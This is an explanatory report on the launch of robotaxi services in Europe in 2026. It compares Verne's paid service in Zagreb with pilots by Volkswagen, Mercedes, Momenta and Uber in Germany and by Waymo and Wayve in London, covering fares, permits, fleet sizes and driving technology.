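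Reports differ slightly on the number of cars. Juurikas (2026), in *Verne robotaxi service launches for PUBLIC in Zagreb with 9 robotaxis*, counted nine on the first day, most reports in May gave ten, and DPA's *Croatia gets Europe's first commercial robotaxi service* (2026) gave eleven. Verne may have added cars over time, or some counts may include a spare. There was roughly one car for every 9 square kilometres, which helps to explain why people in Zagreb rarely saw one. The small fleet also limits the service. If all ten cars were free and evenly spread, each would cover a square 3 kilometres across and could reach a customer within minutes, but if eight were busy, the nearest free car might be on the other side of the city.

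Pony.ai presented the short gap between announcement and launch as evidence that it works efficiently with local partners, but preparation had begun well before the partnership became public. In a video recorded on 30 March, Pejković spoke of four to five months of testing in Zagreb, which puts the start in about November 2025. Part of that time went into adapting the system to European rules. For example, cars may often turn right at a red light in China and the United States, but not in Croatia.

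Zagreb was a surprising place for the launch, since it has fewer than a million inhabitants and several companies had been running programmes in Germany for years. The Next Web attributes the launch there partly to Verne's long discussions with the local authorities, which the company's ties to Rimac's well-known group made easier. Filip Cindrić, Verne's operations director, told the news agency AFP that if the work were easy, London or another big city would already have such a service.

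### A ride from booking to drop-off

The most detailed account of a ride covers one that Pejković took himself. Verne filmed it on 30 March, nine days before the opening, and called it Europe's first commercial robotaxi ride. Juurikas went through the 20-minute video step by step. Because the company was filming its own chief executive, the video is better evidence of how the service works than of how well the car drives.

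Pejković ordered a ride on his phone, and the app assigned him a car labelled V45. It arrived after two minutes, probably because Verne had parked it nearby for the film. The car stopped at the kerb with its doors locked and an operator named Dario in the driver's seat. A recorded voice from an outside loudspeaker asked the customer to unlock the car with the app if it was the right one. This check is useful outside a station, where several identical white cars may be waiting.

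A screen in the back offered Croatian or English, air conditioning controls and a button for calling support. A recorded message told passengers to fasten their seat belts. Simmonds (2026) explains in *Zagreb Passengers Shower Praise on Verne Robotaxi Service* that passengers then started the ride with a button on the same screen. The car carried at most two passengers, and Verne did not allow pets.

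During the ride, the screen showed the cars and streets that the system had detected, along with the remaining distance. Another button let the passenger ask the car to pull over. The car obeyed the traffic lights and left room for a cyclist at a junction. At one point it slowed to 40 km/h where it should have slowed only to 70. Dario said "Reported", and Pejković admitted that such problems take a very long time to fix. A car that drops 30 km/h below the expected speed for no visible reason can surprise the driver behind it.

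Before the passenger got out, the screen switched to the right-hand camera so that he could check for approaching cyclists and traffic. Everyone had to get out on the right because the left rear door did not open, a safety setting that Verne still wanted to change.

Pejković also said that the car can drive without an internet connection. Once the operators are gone, it will contact a member of staff in the operations centre when it can't determine what to do. That person can choose an action for it, such as confirming that it may pass an obstacle, but cannot steer or brake. This fits the EU's rules on remote assistance, but it means that a car that needs help with an obstacle will have to wait if it has lost its connection.

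Two journalists tried the service in early May. The AFP reporter, whose account appeared in The Star's *Europe's first commercial robotaxi service rolls out in Croatia* (2026), had a mostly smooth trip, but the car stopped abruptly when an oncoming vehicle swerved into the wrong lane. A recorded voice apologised for the braking, and the operator never had to step in. The reporter for Claims Journal watched the car overtake slower traffic and steer smoothly around a manhole. Both accounts support Verne's claim that the system does the driving. Two rides are too few to show how often it fails, because even a system that needed help on one ride in ten would complete most rides without it.

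Verne published little evidence on whether its cars could drive safely without operators. Cindrić told AFP that most rides needed no intervention and that there had been no reported collisions over tens of thousands of kilometres. "Most" could mean 60% or 99%, and even 99% would be far too low for a driverless service, because at 100 rides a day it would mean one ride a day needing intervention. Many private motorists drive tens of thousands of kilometres without a collision, and Verne's cars had operators who could prevent one. Cindrić also said that 90% of riders gave the service four or five stars. These riders had volunteered to try something new for €1.99, so their ratings are better evidence of comfort than of safety.

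### The fare

A ride that Pejković posted on LinkedIn covered 17.4 kilometres in 26 minutes and cost €1.99, according to HrTurizam.hr's *Verne launches robotaxi service in Zagreb, citizens are already booking rides* (2026). In Your Pocket's *Taxi 1717* (2026) lists rates of €2 to start and €1 per kilometre, so the same trip would cost €19.40 by taxi. Verne was cheaper at any distance because its whole fare was one cent less than the taxi's starting charge.

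Other Zagreb taxis cost more. For a trip of 5 kilometres, two established firms displayed maximum fares of €7.80 and €7.90 in June, and some taxis waiting at the main railway station displayed €85. Croatia Week's *Zagreb taxi drivers charging up to €85 for 5km journeys* (2026) reported that this is legal because Croatia does not cap taxi fares as long as the driver displays the maximum on the door. Verne's customers paid about a quarter of the established firms' maximum price for a short trip, and about a tenth of Taxi 1717's price for a ride as long as Pejković's.

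Verne could not have made money at that fare. A car making 26-minute trips back to back, with no empty driving, would take in about €4.60 an hour, and ten such cars working the full 14 hours would take in about €640 a day. That would probably not cover the operators' wages, let alone electricity, cleaning, repairs or the cars themselves.

Verne's App Store description limited the fixed price to "a short period only", and Pejković told AFP that it was meant to attract users and encourage feedback and would probably rise as the service grew. HrTurizam.hr compared it with the low early prices of Uber and the delivery company Glovo, which both companies raised once customers had formed a habit. The comparison is fair on price, but a robotaxi company also has to cut its costs by removing the operator, and raising fares does not help with that.

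The low fare also makes the waiting list hard to interpret. Four thousand people wanted a ride in a self-driving car for less than €2. Verne would have to raise its price to learn how many would pay €7 for 5 kilometres, about what an ordinary taxi costs.

### Testing the claim

Both companies' launch statements said Zagreb had "Europe's first commercial robotaxi service." The claim is about the place, not the technology, since the car and its driving system are both Chinese. newmobility.news' *The robotaxi has arrived in Europe… if you live in Zagreb* (2026) called it accurate. The Next Web more cautiously wrote of "what it is calling" the first. Whether the claim is true depends on all three of its main words.

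"Robotaxi" is the easiest to defend. Passengers chose their own pick-up point and destination, and an automated system drove them there. The operator kept his hands off the wheel unless something went wrong. Verne could fairly use the word for a car with a safety operator on board, as other developers do. But many people understand a robotaxi to be a car with nobody at the wheel, and the companies knew this when they chose their headline. Verne's description of its rides as "fully autonomous", with operators "only supervising", did not resolve the ambiguity, because a driver using a Level 2 system also supervises. In April 2026 Verne had not yet shown in Zagreb that its cars could run without the operator.

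The word "commercial" is more doubtful, mainly because access was restricted. A taxi company that carried only 300 approved customers in ten cars, and paid more for its drivers than it earned in fares, would probably call this a trial. "Paid pilot" would have been more accurate. The low introductory price is a weaker objection, since Verne still charged money and businesses often sell at a loss to attract customers. Local rules also limited what Verne could sell. As late as December 2026, the city still had to amend one of its decisions before commercial rides without an operator could begin, according to *Tomašević priprema grad za Rimčeve robotaksije, otvara im gotovo sve ulice!* (Antunović, 2026).

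Whether Verne was "first" depends on which earlier services count. Automated vehicles had already carried passengers in Europe for years. The French company EasyMile ran 12-seat shuttles on public roads in Toulouse and in German towns such as Bad Birnbach and Monheim am Rhein, and Tech.eu credits it with offering the first fully driverless Level 4 shuttle. In Leuven, Belgium, the Chinese company WeRide operated an automated bus with the public transport company De Lijn. But the developer of a fixed-route shuttle can study every junction in advance, whereas Verne's cars had to handle any trip within 90 square kilometres.

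Remote driving had also put cars with nobody inside on European roads. Elmo in Estonia and Vay, which began in Germany, have a person in an office drive a rental car to the customer, who then drives it. These companies charge customers and have no employee in the car, but a human does all the driving, so their cars are not robotaxis.

Volkswagen's subsidiary Moia came closer, letting passengers in Berlin ride in automated ID. Buzz vans. newmobility.news described this as still an experiment and not an approved commercial business. Verne's service was experimental too. The clearest difference is that Verne sold its rides as a commercial service, which is little evidence of which system drove better.

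A stronger counterexample is Moscow, which is in Europe but outside the EU. The Russian technology company Yandex was already selling robotaxi rides in one district there in 2023, with a safety operator in the car. Verne's claim is therefore wrong for Europe as a whole. Within the EU, Verne does seem to have been the first company to sell rides in self-driving cars between points of the passenger's choice, if one accepts a safety operator in every car and a waiting list for customers.

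That is still an achievement, because Waymo, which is far more experienced, was only preparing its London service in April. Verne also had to persuade the authorities, set up an operations centre and adapt a Chinese system to an old European city with trams. But none of this required the system to drive without an operator, which is the hardest step and the one that could make the business profitable. Verne told AFP in May that it aimed to remove the operator by the end of 2026 if the authorities agreed. By October it was testing rides without an operator and expected to open them to the public in 2027, according to tportal's *Verne* (2026).

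## Volkswagen, Mercedes and Momenta in Germany

German law has allowed driverless vehicles since 2021, but nobody was selling robotaxi rides to the public there when Uber, Pony.ai and Verne made their announcement on 26 March 2026. Volkswagen was testing self-driving vans in Hamburg. Momenta and Uber had promised to test cars in Munich before the end of the year, and Mercedes-Benz was working on a robotaxi for Abu Dhabi. By early December, selected passengers could ride free in Hamburg and Munich with a safety operator on board. Mercedes still described its robotaxi as a development goal.

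### Volkswagen's vans in Hamburg

Volkswagen's subsidiary Moia runs a ridepooling service in Hamburg, where human drivers pick up several passengers heading in roughly the same direction. Its self-driving van, the ID. Buzz AD, looks almost like the electric ID. Buzz that Volkswagen sells to families, apart from a black hood on the roof, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* (2026). Volkswagen chose Mobileye to supply the driving system, as Verne did for its two-seater. But Volkswagen already had a finished van with a steering wheel, so it could put a safety operator in the driver's seat and start testing on public roads.

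The Hamburg tests belong to a project called Alike, which began in October 2023 with a budget of €52 million, half of it from the federal government. Its aim is to find out how passengers could book self-driving buses as part of public transport, according to Radio Hamburg's *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet*. Moia also works with the public transport companies of Berlin and Oslo, and by April 2026 passengers in Berlin were riding in its vans on a trial basis. When the Zagreb partners announced their service, Volkswagen had been testing in a European city much longer than Verne, but it had no service to sell yet.

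Moia opened its Hamburg trial to passengers on 15 July, more than three months after Verne's first paid rides. Only registered users whom Moia had selected could book, at first in Moia's own app and soon also in the Hamburg transport association's app, according to trend.at's *VW-Tochter startet Fahrten mit selbstfahrenden Kleinbussen* (2026). The vans serve Winterhude, Barmbek and Wandsbek, three districts north and east of the centre, Radio Hamburg's *Moia bietet Fahrten mit selbstfahrenden Kleinbussen an* reported. Popa (2026) noted in *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* that the rides were free and every van carried a safety operator.

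By 3 December, more than 1,000 people in Hamburg could book a ride. Moia has ten vans in the project, or about 100 registered riders per van, compared with about 30 approved customers per car at Verne a month after its launch. These figures are a poor measure of how well the vehicles drive, but the Hamburg trial is at least as large as the Zagreb one was in its early weeks.

Moia's spokesman told Radio Hamburg that the tests were going to plan, but Alike was supposed to end in October 2026 and now runs until the end of June 2027. The technology may need more time, or the partners may want to carry more passengers before they write their conclusions. Figures on how often the operators had to intervene would help show which, but Moia's December statement contained none.

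The city's transport company, Hochbahn, takes part in Alike with another ten vehicles, from the shuttle maker Holon. It is further behind and expects to carry its first passengers, its own employees, in January 2027, followed by selected members of the public.

### When the operators might leave the vans

Moia can keep testing under a German test permit as long as a safety operator is on board. Driverless service would need full approval of the van and its operating area. Radio Hamburg's December report gives no date for removing the operators.

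Volkswagen intends to start series production of the ID. Buzz AD at its commercial vehicle plant in Hannover in 2027. Later changes to a vehicle can require a new approval, so Volkswagen has good reason to seek approval for the production van, with its final sensors and computers. This and the extension of Alike to mid-2027 make driverless rides for the public in Hamburg unlikely before the second half of that year.

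The factory also makes Volkswagen the company in this group most likely to reach the small-series limit of 1,500 vehicles of one type registered in the EU per year. A van plant could build that many in weeks, while Verne and Momenta could expand for a long time before reaching the limit. Vans exported to the United States would not count towards it, which may be one reason Volkswagen is pursuing both markets at once.

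In America, too, Volkswagen is starting with operators on board. AutoTechInsight's *MOIA America and Uber begin testing autonomous ID. Buzz robo-taxis* reported in April 2026 that the two companies had begun testing ten vehicles in Los Angeles, wanted more than 100, and hoped to open a service there by late 2026. They planned driverless rides in other American cities after 2027.

Volkswagen may also want a second supplier of self-driving technology. In October 2026 its commercial vehicle division showed a self-driving ID. Buzz at a Berlin event held by the American chip company Nvidia. Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* lists the division among several European customers building on Nvidia's Hyperion, a standard set of computers and sensors for automated cars. A carmaker can combine Hyperion with Nvidia's driving software or with its own. Volkswagen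 would probably not drop Mobileye just before series production, but a van that can accept different systems would give it more bargaining power in its next price negotiation.

### Selling rides to a city

Volkswagen mainly wants to sell to public transport operators, whereas the Zagreb service sells rides directly to passengers through an app. An operator would get a fleet of vans, the driving system and the software that assigns passengers to the vans, and would offer the rides alongside its buses and trains.

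A shared van can charge passengers less than a taxi and still earn as much per kilometre. Suppose three people want to travel 6, 5 and 4 kilometres in the same direction. Three taxis would drive 15 kilometres to carry them, while one van might drive 9, including detours. If each passenger pays €4, the van takes in €12, or €1.33 per kilometre. At that rate, taxis would charge them €6.67 each on average, so the van's fares are 40% lower.

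Ridepooling works only if the software finds passengers who can share the van. When the van carries only the first passenger, it earns €4 for 6 kilometres, half as much per kilometre as on a shared trip. Passengers get a lower fare but a longer trip, because the van stops for others. Ridepooling therefore needs many users in a compact area, and 1,000 registered riders spread over three districts will often travel alone. The Hamburg trial cannot yet show whether the vans will fill up, though it can show whether passengers like them.

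A city also values trips that a taxi company would rather avoid. Taking an elderly passenger 2 kilometres to a railway station brings in very little money, but for the transport operator, the trip may replace a nearly empty bus or lead someone to leave a car at home. The operator can therefore pay to keep vans available in outer districts, much as it pays for bus routes that lose money. Uber earns from each trip, so it has a strong incentive to send its cars to the airport, where fares are higher.

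The driver's wage matters more for van services than for ordinary buses. A bus driver's pay might be spread over 40 passengers at rush hour, while a van driver's is spread over two or three. Without that wage, a city could afford to run small vehicles where it now runs a large bus once an hour, but it saves nothing as long as every van has a safety operator.

Contracts with public transport operators appeal to Volkswagen because they bring steadier income. An operator that signs for several years bears most of the risk of low ridership, whereas Verne loses money on every idle car. But this business grows more slowly, because public operators have to hold tenders and find money in their budgets, and there are far fewer of them than there are taxi passengers. They may also hesitate to be the first to run vans without a safety driver, since voters will blame the city for an accident.

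Volkswagen has not committed to just one of these businesses. It is preparing the same van for Uber's customers in Los Angeles, and Popa reports that it also plans an American launch with Beep, which runs automated shuttles. If cities are slow to buy the vans built in Hannover, they can be used as taxis.

### Mercedes and its chauffeured car without a chauffeur

Mercedes sells driver assistance to private buyers and is also developing a robotaxi. The two are easy to confuse because some of the same partners work on both. In 2022 Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system for certain motorways, in Germany. With Nvidia, it has also developed a driver assistance system that follows a route through city streets from start to destination. It is Level 2, like Tesla's FSD (Supervised).

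The robotaxi is a version of the S-Class, Mercedes's large luxury saloon. Mercedes is developing it with Momenta and Lumo, a taxi company from the United Arab Emirates, and the partners describe it as the world's first premium robotaxi, according to The Next Web's *Self-driving firm Momenta opens $752mn Hong Kong IPO*. They plan to offer it in Abu Dhabi, which is an easier place to start than Stuttgart because it has little rain, wide roads and many hotel guests who are used to paying for a chauffeur.

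An S-Class costs well over €100,000 without self-driving sensors, while Pony.ai hopes to get a complete robotaxi below $33,000. The difference matters less if the car is busy. Suppose the Mercedes costs €100,000 more and runs for five years. At 20 rides a day, the extra cost is €2.74 a ride, which people who usually hire chauffeured limousines might not notice. At five rides a day, it is about €11. A luxury robotaxi therefore needs enough customers willing to pay high fares to keep it busy, and few European cities outside London and Paris clearly have them.

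On 16 October 2026 Mercedes and Nvidia extended their partnership. Mercedes contributes the vehicle and its operating system, MB.OS, and Nvidia supplies the Hyperion hardware, the Alpamayo driving software and the Halos safety tools. Mercedes technology chief Jörg Burzer called Nvidia "our most important strategic partner in automated driving" (Zurvas, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*).

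Burzer also described the city assistance system as the first from Mercedes "for the western world". The qualification makes sense because Mercedes uses Momenta's driver assistance in China. Mercedes probably plans a similar split for robotaxis, with Momenta in China and the Gulf and Nvidia in Europe and America. That would also spare it some questions from Western governments about Chinese software. Mercedes is still investing in Momenta. It was already a shareholder, and TechNode's *Momenta launches Hong Kong IPO* (2026) lists it among the strategic investors in Momenta's share offering that summer.

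The October agreement gave no reason to expect a European service soon. The companies spoke of highly automated driving "in the next decade", and Nordqvist (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving*, described automated luxury-car services as "a development objective". Potter wrote a week later that none of the European projects based on Nvidia's platform was running as a full commercial service and that most still needed approval. Mercedes has the best-known car of the companies in this section but has shown the least progress on European roads.

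Mercedes is further from a robotaxi launch in Germany than some reports suggest. Momenta's partner in Munich is Uber, and the Mercedes project with Lumo is in Abu Dhabi. Jha (2026), in *Momenta prepares $1bn Hong Kong IPO*, wrote that Momenta had robotaxi partnerships with Uber and Mercedes "covering projects in Munich and Abu Dhabi", which could be misread to mean that self-driving S-Classes are about to carry passengers in Munich.

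### Momenta and the data from other people's cars

Cao Xudong, who had worked at Microsoft's research division, founded Momenta in 2016. The company is based in Suzhou, near Shanghai, and has a research centre in Stuttgart. Its shareholders include Toyota, General Motors, the Chinese carmaker SAIC and the German supplier Bosch, according to Ngui, Wu and Zhang in *Chinese Self-Driver Momenta to Launch Hong Kong IPO Next Week*. Momenta sells driver assistance to carmakers and does not build cars itself. These sales pay for part of its work on robotaxis.

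Momenta calls this its "two-leg strategy". In September 2025 it said that carmakers had sold 400,000 vehicles with its driver assistance, and by its stock market listing in July 2026 the total had reached one million. Each of these cars can send back recordings from ordinary traffic, and their drivers pay to run them. Pony.ai and Waymo gather most of their driving data with their own robotaxis, which they have to buy and maintain.

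Beecham's *Q&A with Momenta* (2025) explains that Momenta treats driver assistance and Level 4 as two stages of one technology, with shared software, data and methods for checking safety. The company uses the recordings to train a world model, the kind of traffic simulation that Pony.ai also uses. KrASIA's *Momenta makes public debut in Hong Kong, puts physical AI in spotlight* describes how the current version, R7, learns.

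Momenta first selects useful driving data, because most driving is uneventful and teaches the software little. The company has extracted over 100 million pieces of what it calls "golden data" from more than 12 billion kilometres of driving, or roughly one for every 120 kilometres. A good candidate would be a moment when a child runs after a ball, or when the human driver brakes but the assistance system would have kept going.

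The software then practises in a closed-loop simulation, where its decisions change what happens next. If it pulls out in front of a van, the simulated van brakes or swerves, and the software has to deal with the result. In a recording, the van would do the same thing whatever the software decided. This matters because small errors add up, and a car that drifts slightly towards the kerb is soon in a situation that no careful human driver ever recorded.

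The last part is reinforcement learning, in which the software tries many actions and gets a higher score for those that turn out well. Until then, it has mostly imitated human drivers. Reinforcement learning lets it find responses that aren't in the recordings, and Momenta can make it repeat rare emergencies thousands of times without endangering anyone.

The scale of Momenta's data is impressive even at the lower of two published figures, KrASIA's 12 billion kilometres. Ten test cars driving 200 kilometres a day would need more than 16,000 years to cover that distance. Yicai Global's *Major NOA Supplier Momenta Files for Hong Kong IPO* gives 120 billion kilometres, which is much less plausible. About a million cars were on the road, so each would have had to drive 120,000 kilometres on average, and most were less than a year old.

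But the quantity of recordings does not show whether the approach will produce a driverless car for Munich. The foreign brands that use Momenta's assistance, including Mercedes, Audi and Toyota, do so in China, so most of the recordings presumably show Chinese streets. They will contain many scooters but few cyclists who expect a turning car to wait, as cyclists in Bavaria do. A supervised car also has a human driver who prevents the worst outcomes. The recordings usefully show when that driver stepped in, but billions of kilometres with a person at the wheel do not prove that the system could have managed alone.

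Momenta has much less experience running cars without safety operators. In September 2025 it planned to start a commercial service without them in Shanghai by the end of the year, and it received permits for such rides in January 2026. In June, The Next Web still called its robotaxi work "early but ambitious" and noted that it earned almost nothing. Pony.ai was well ahead in operating without safety operators when it arrived in Zagreb.

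The assistance business gives Momenta time to catch up. Its revenue rose from 743 million yuan in 2023 to 2.41 billion in 2025, and almost 80% of that went to research and development. Ngui and colleagues report that losses grew to 3.5 billion yuan, but TechNode cites an adjusted loss that excludes certain items and shrank to about 303 million. The listing raised HK$6.8 billion, and Momenta wants to spend about a fifth of it, around $170 million, on bringing robotaxis to market. That would buy several thousand cars at Pony.ai's target price, but it wouldn't also pay for the people and depots to run them.

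### The Munich pilot

Uber and Momenta announced their Munich project at the city's motor show in September 2025. Momenta (2025) promised only to test Level 4 cars there in 2026, but Gasgoo's *Uber, Momenta to co-launch Robotaxi service in Munich in 2026* (2025) reported that a robotaxi service would begin operating that year. When the Zagreb announcement came in March 2026, the Munich project offered no passenger rides, and Momenta did not yet have the German permit the pilot would need.

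The KBA granted that permit in July. It allows Momenta to test Level 4 cars on urban roads throughout Germany without applying again for each city, and Momenta says it is the first Chinese company to get one. Monika (2026) points out in *Momenta secures nationwide permit for L4 testing on German urban roads* that the permit covers testing, not unrestricted commercial service. The advantage of a nationwide permit may also end with the tests, because driverless operation requires local approval of each operating area.

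Passengers could join Uber and Momenta's Munich pilot from 18 November. It covers much of the north of the city, including the neighbourhoods around the Olympic Park (Monika, 2026, *Uber, Momenta launch Robotaxi pilot operation in Munich*). People register in the Uber app, and Uber admits them in stages. Uber may then offer them a self-driving car when they order an UberX, Electric or Comfort ride inside the area. The rides are free, and every car has a safety operator. The launch report does not name the car model or the company that owns and maintains the fleet.

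Schock (2026) adds in *Uber und Momenta starten Robotaxi-Pilot in München* that passengers can get in and out only at fixed stops. This makes the task easier than in Zagreb, where Verne's customers chose their own pick-up points, so the Munich pilot tests less of what a taxi does. A car that stops only at places its developer has checked never has to decide whether it may wait in front of a driveway or on a cycle lane. Fixed stops are still a sensible way to start in a new city, and Waymo has also restricted where its cars stop.

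Uber made a clever choice in offering the ride within UberX, because it doesn't have to persuade anyone to choose a new service. Christoph Weigler, who runs Uber in Germany, presented the pilot as the start of a phase in which robotaxis and ordinary cars work on the same platform. Shuo Xie, the head of Momenta's robotaxi business, said that every kilometre in Munich would help the system understand the road. At the end of 2026, the partners probably benefit more from this driving than they would from any fares.

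In June 2026, Uber announced a robotaxi project in Munich with Nvidia and the Israeli developer Autobrains, in addition to its project there with Momenta. Uber and Nvidia had said in March that they planned to bring robotaxis to 28 cities on four continents (Parodi, 2026, *Uber, Autonomous Mobility Firms to Launch Europe’s First Commercial Robotaxis*). Momenta therefore has to compete for Uber's customers with Nvidia, which supplies Mercedes.

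Uber and Momenta did what they had promised for 2026, six weeks before the year ended. Schock found no date for the harder step, rides without a safety operator, and no price for a later commercial service. Cao has spoken of preparing for driverless service in Germany, but the pilot is too new to show whether his cars are close to ready for it.

### Germany beside Zagreb

In late March 2026, the Zagreb partners were the only ones of the four about to charge passengers, and by early December none of the German projects was doing so. The gap in technology is smaller. All the public services that had opened by then had started with a safety operator, and the table shows how much of Zagreb's lead came from the decision to sell rides early. The columns from "Vehicle" to "Permit" are as of late March.

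| Project | Vehicle | Driving system | Fleet operator | Booking channel | Safety operator | Paying public | Permit | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verne, Pony.ai and Uber, Zagreb | Arcfox Alpha T5 | Pony.ai Gen-7 | Verne | Verne and Uber apps planned | Not stated | Not yet; launch "soon" | Croatian permission for tests; Verne seeking further approvals | Booking in both apps; tests without an operator; driverless rides for the public expected in 2027 |
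| Volkswagen (Moia), Hamburg | ID. Buzz AD | Mobileye | Moia | Not yet open to passengers | Yes | No | German test permit | Free shared rides for over 1,000 registered people; operator on board |
| Mercedes-Benz | S-Class | Momenta for Abu Dhabi; Nvidia a partner | Lumo in Abu Dhabi; none named for Europe | None in Europe | No European service | No | No European service | Wider Nvidia partnership; Level 4 service still a development goal |
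| Momenta and Uber, Munich | Not stated | Momenta | Not stated | Uber app planned | Passenger rides not yet begun | No | Nationwide KBA test permit followed in July | Free rides for selected Uber customers since 18 November; operator on board |

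## Waymo, Wayve, Baidu, WeRide and the smaller European projects

Waymo planned for London to become, in 2026, the first European city where anyone could book a driverless car. In early December it was still testing there with safety operators. The self-driving cars that Londoners could book came from Wayve, a British developer with about a dozen on the Uber app, each with a licensed driver. The Chinese developers Baidu and WeRide also had plans for Europe and had both started in Switzerland.

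### Waymo's missed dates

In October 2025, Waymo (2025) announced plans to offer rides in London "with no human behind the wheel" in 2026, with the company Moove looking after the fleet. It planned to begin with a few cars and safety operators in a 259-square-kilometre area, according to newmobility.news' *Waymo to launch self-driving taxis in London in 2026* (2025). That is almost three times the area Verne opened with in Zagreb.

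In late January Waymo gave more specific dates for its London launch. Road Safety GB's *Waymo aims for September launch for driverless taxis* (2026) reported plans for a pilot in April and a public service from as soon as September. Reuters' *US robotaxi group Waymo aims to launch in London* (2026) gave the fourth quarter as the target. In June the Greater London Authority (2026) reported that Waymo was testing 100 vehicles with drivers but no passengers. At the end of November, Waymo was still telling Londoners that it did not offer commercial rides.

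Waymo wants to use Britain's new permits for automated passenger services, which allow driverless rides. The scheme took effect on 15 May, and operators could apply from 22 May. They need a permit from the government's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency and the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. Wright (2026) reports in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* that neither Waymo nor its two rivals, Wayve (with Uber) and Baidu (with Lyft's taxi app Freenow), had formally applied by mid-October.

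Anonymous sources told the *Financial Times* that TfL was to blame for refusing to produce the guidelines applicants needed. Kersley (2026) spoke to TfL insiders, operators and researchers for *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* and found more causes, including infighting at TfL, a power struggle at City Hall and the limits of the technology. The national government had also changed. Keir Starmer's ministers had agreed an accelerated timetable in 2025, but Andy Burnham's team seemed uneasy about the pace, according to Wright. Waymo had not applied for a permit, so it had not been refused one, but any application made before TfL published its guidance would have been partly guesswork.

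TfL has good reason to be careful because it consents only once. Its strategy director, Christine Calderato, told the London Assembly that TfL cannot put conditions on a permit it does not issue and has "no further ongoing role" once the cars are on the street. If a fleet later blocked bus lanes, TfL would have to ask the government to act. The Assembly's transport committee wants TfL to have the power to issue permits, withdraw them and limit fleet sizes once the full law takes effect in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

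### Wayve's dozen cars

Wayve and Uber avoided the new permit by operating under the rules for minicabs, which British law calls private hire vehicles. They began carrying paying passengers on 3 September. The rules require separate licences for the operator, the driver and the vehicle. Uber and the drivers already had theirs, and TfL licensed the cars in August, as newmobility.news' *London clears Wayve and Uber for supervised robotaxi rides* (2026) explained. TfL approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee.

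This shortcut requires a person to stay in the driver's seat. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, points out that the licensed driver remains legally responsible throughout the journey, even while the software is driving. A Bloomberg reporter who tried the service said the driver's hands hovered over the steering wheel. Wayve and Uber intend to remove the driver, but Uber's head of autonomous mobility, Sarfraz Maredia, said the approval process was "still playing out", according to Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026).

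The cars are electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es. Anyone who orders an UberX, Uber Electric or Uber Comfort may be offered one at no extra cost and can switch to an ordinary car before it arrives. Passengers unlock the doors in the app and start the trip either there or on a screen that shows the car's planned path. At the launch, Wayve (2026) said they can go anywhere in London except the airports. They pay a fare, unlike passengers in Hamburg and Munich, but don't have to join a waiting list as Verne's first customers did.

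Few Londoners will get a Wayve ride, though. Kersley counted 12 cars at the launch, on an app that also has 45,000 licensed drivers. Greater London covers about 1,570 square kilometres, so there was one car for every 130 square kilometres, compared with one for every 9 in Zagreb. Uber's head of product, Wendy Lee, told the news agency AFP that the companies would "start off small" (Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*).

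### Detailed maps or one learned model

Waymo prepares for each new city in stages. In London, it first tested its cars on a closed course while trained staff drove them by hand for tens of thousands of miles on public roads. It used the recorded data to train the system in a simulated London. The system then started driving on real streets with a specialist behind the wheel. Waymo lists 19 boroughs and the City of London as areas for mapping and safety checks.

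Like Pony.ai's cars in Zagreb, Waymo's cars compare what their lidar, radar and cameras detect with a detailed map. Waymo says these sensors can detect objects up to 300 metres away, day or night. The drawback of relying on a map is that someone has to make one for each city, and the car must detect when roadworks have made it inaccurate.

Wayve uses end-to-end learning. A conventional system has separate programs for recognition, prediction and planning, and each passes only a summary to the next. For example, the first might report "pedestrian, standing, one metre from the kerb" and leave out that the pedestrian has just glanced over her shoulder at the traffic. An end-to-end system is a single neural network that turns sensor data directly into a path, so it can use the glance if it has learned in training that glances matter.

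To train such a network, engineers give it recordings of driving and have it predict what the car should do next. They measure how far the prediction is from what a good driver did, adjust the network slightly, and repeat this many millions of times. They don't write rules for particular situations, such as mini-roundabouts. They hope the network learns general habits, such as slowing down when the view is blocked, that also work in cities that weren't in the recordings.

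The weakness of this approach is that errors are harder to trace. If a conventional system brakes for no reason, engineers can check whether it saw an object that wasn't there or predicted a movement that didn't happen. A single network doesn't separate these steps, which also makes it harder to show a regulator that a fix has worked. Wayve is working on tools to help, including LINGO, which explains in ordinary language what a driving model is doing, and GAIA, which generates realistic driving videos that can serve as a simulator.

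Waymo and Wayve differ mainly in how much local work they expect to do before opening in a city. Both companies train their software on driving data, say that it generalises to new places, and fit sensors all around their cars.

That matters most in small places. Suppose mapping and checking the streets costs £10 million in a city with 1,000 robotaxis and £1 million in a town with 20. Over five years, that is £2,000 per car per year in the city and £10,000 in the town. If Wayve can do without most of this work, it could serve towns that Waymo would have to leave out. It could also sell its system to carmakers, whose customers expect to drive anywhere.

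### What London has seen so far

The London trials do not yet show which approach is better. Wayve's service area is much larger than any other in Europe, and its ability to drive across a city of narrow, crooked streets is impressive. But Wayve is a London company that has tested there for years, so its performance there provides little evidence of how well its model would work in new cities. Waymo has more to adapt to, because its system learned to drive mainly in America, on the other side of the road, and its Jaguars in London still have the steering wheel on the left.

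Public knowledge of how the cars drive comes largely from anecdotes. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, Wolmar (2026), a transport writer and long-standing sceptic, describes overtaking a test car that had stopped in a one-way street, apparently unable to determine whether a car that was parking was in its way. He does not name the operator. On 27 June a Waymo car collided with an oncoming motorbike while trying to turn right off the Old Kent Road (O'Malley (2026), in the newsletter *Odds and Ends of History*). A photograph of the incident, which many people took as proof that self-driving cars are dangerous, proves little unless it is known whether the system or a staff member was driving, because Waymo's staff also drive the cars manually.

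Better evidence would need far more driving. Suppose human drivers in London have one injury crash per million miles. To be 95% confident that a system is no worse, a company would need about 3 million miles without one. If each car drove 100 miles a day, Waymo's 100 cars would cover that distance in 300 days and Wayve's 12 cars in almost seven years. Even then, the result would apply to the system together with its operator, who is there to prevent crashes.

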